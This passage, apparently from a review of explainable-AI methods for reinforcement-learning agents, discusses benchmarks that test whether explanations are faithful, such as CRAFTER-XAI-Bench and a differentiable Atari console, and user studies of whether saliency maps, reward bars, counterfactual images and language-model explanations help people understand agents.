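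Explanations in words need similar tests, since a language model can turn a noisy attribution into a confident story. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built CRAFTER-XAI-Bench to measure this. It uses three policies for Crafter, a game of gathering resources and making tools. One policy seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a policy, a game state and a question such as why the policy made a pickaxe and not a sword. A language model scores each explanation in four steps:

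1. Derive five predictions from the explanation, each stating an edit to the game state and the action the policy should then take.
2. Make each edit.
3. Run the policy on the edited state.
4. Count the share of predictions that match the policy's actual action.

The policy decides which predictions are correct, so a plausible story earns nothing by itself. The benchmark also has a language model rate how fluent each explanation is:

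| How the explanation was produced | Correct predictions | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of standard tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, after rereading its draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| The same, after testing its claims on the policy | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The language model had access to tools including SHAP and a search for counterfactual states, but they hardly helped until it treated its draft as a list of hypotheses and tested them by editing the game state and running the policy. In a comparison starting from identical drafts, testing the claims beat rereading the draft in 34 of the 41 scenarios.

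Kim and colleagues acknowledge that each explanation is tested on its own set of predictions, so one that makes only simple claims may get an easier test. They also did not compare their method with one that queries the policy equally often without targeting particular claims, and their study had no human participants. On three familiar datasets about diabetes, credit and criminal records, a language model with no tools got the highest score, 0.74, where guessing would give 0.5. It presumably knew what usually predicts diabetes. An expert could likewise score well by explaining a driving policy from general knowledge of driving, so a fair test should include situations where the policy behaves unlike a normal driver.

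All these tests infer the mechanism from behaviour, whereas *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) starts from a mechanism that is fully known. It rebuilds the Atari 2600 console in software that can also compute gradients, and the rebuilt console's memory and screen exactly match those of a reference emulator on 64 games. Because every step from the joystick to the screen is known, anyone can check whether an attribution has found the right one.

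The first example from Maier and colleagues shows that a gradient can be zero even when an input has an effect. In Space Invaders, pushing the joystick right moves the player's cannon, but the gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is exactly zero because the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number, which changes in steps. Maier and colleagues replaced the steps with a smooth approximation for the gradient calculation only. The gradient then fell entirely on the cannon, with the correct signs for left and right and zero for up and down.

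IG on the original console would fail in the same way, because it would add up slopes of zero. The completeness check would reveal this failure, since the shares would sum to zero although the screen had changed. A driving policy can contain similar jumps if it rounds a reading or sorts objects into categories before deciding. Maier and colleagues have not yet ranked any attribution methods on their console, and it contains no learned policy. It could be used for such a test, but it does not yet provide evidence about agents.

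### Whether explanations help people

A correct attribution is useful to an investigator only if people draw the right conclusions from it. Asking people whether they like an explanation doesn't measure this. Zuo and colleagues showed 63 participants nine game situations with VisionMask's maps, and over 89 percent found the maps helpful, but the researchers didn't test whether participants understood the agents any better. Huber and colleagues warn that user studies alone may measure how convincing the maps look.

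*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) tested whether saliency maps helped non-experts identify what an agent relied on, in a case where the researchers knew the answer. Participants watched videos of two agents playing Breakout. One relied on hint pixels that the researchers had added to the screen, and the other played normally. From the videos alone, 67.7 percent thought the first agent was mainly following the ball. After watching the same videos with saliency maps, 67.7 percent named the hint pixels, and 58.1 percent correctly chose the other agent as more robust.

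This is encouraging evidence that maps can help people spot a flawed agent. But every participant saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement may come from watching twice. The flaw was also unusually easy to see because the misleading signal had its own area of the screen. A map can't separate two signals in the same place, such as the brightness and wetness of a road.

The flaws people notice can depend on the kind of explanation they see. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) compared saliency maps with bars that split the agent's predicted reward into parts, such as damage to enemies and damage to allies. The agent's predictions were too pessimistic because it had learned them while still making exploratory moves. Only eight participants noticed this, and all of them had seen the reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when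 it predicted it would die, ten had seen saliency maps. If half of all participants saw maps, at least ten of those 15 would have seen them by chance about 15 percent of the time, so the evidence for the bars is stronger.

Counterfactual images can expose a flaw through what stays the same in them. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) includes examples for a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own laser cannon. In the images generated to get a different action from this agent, other things changed but the cannon stayed where it was. In those for a normal agent, the cannon sometimes moved. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) describes a good test of whether people notice such clues. Participants had to pick which of two agents was flawed, with and without explanations. One group saw generated images and the other saw the most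 similar frames from real games, which separates the benefit of generated images from the benefit of seeing any extra frames.

Generated images also have to be believable. In *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019), participants rated the realism of generated images at 4.00 out of 6 on average, compared with 4.97 for images from the actual game and 1.93 for images from a simplified version of the generator.

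Recent studies have mostly tested explanations in words. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants predicted an agent's next action, read an explanation and predicted again. Explanations from the paper's new method multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by about 4 to 18 compared with no explanation or two simpler kinds. Multiplying the odds by 4 would raise a 30 percent chance of being right to about 63 percent. The study found no significant difference between the new method's explanations and those written by human experts. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports that people answered more prediction questions correctly after receiving answers to queries about a team of agents. Neither study tested saliency maps, and predicting the next action is easier than finding the cause of a rare failure.

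*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested whether participants could work out what event triggered a change in a driving agent's behaviour. Four of the five who watched a short selection of video clips guessed the trigger correctly, compared with two of the eight who could search for clips by describing events. The groups are too small for a firm comparison. Three participants became less confident because they could not find the clips they needed to test their guesses. One said that even a hundred videos of the same behaviour would not help, "because I need to refute".
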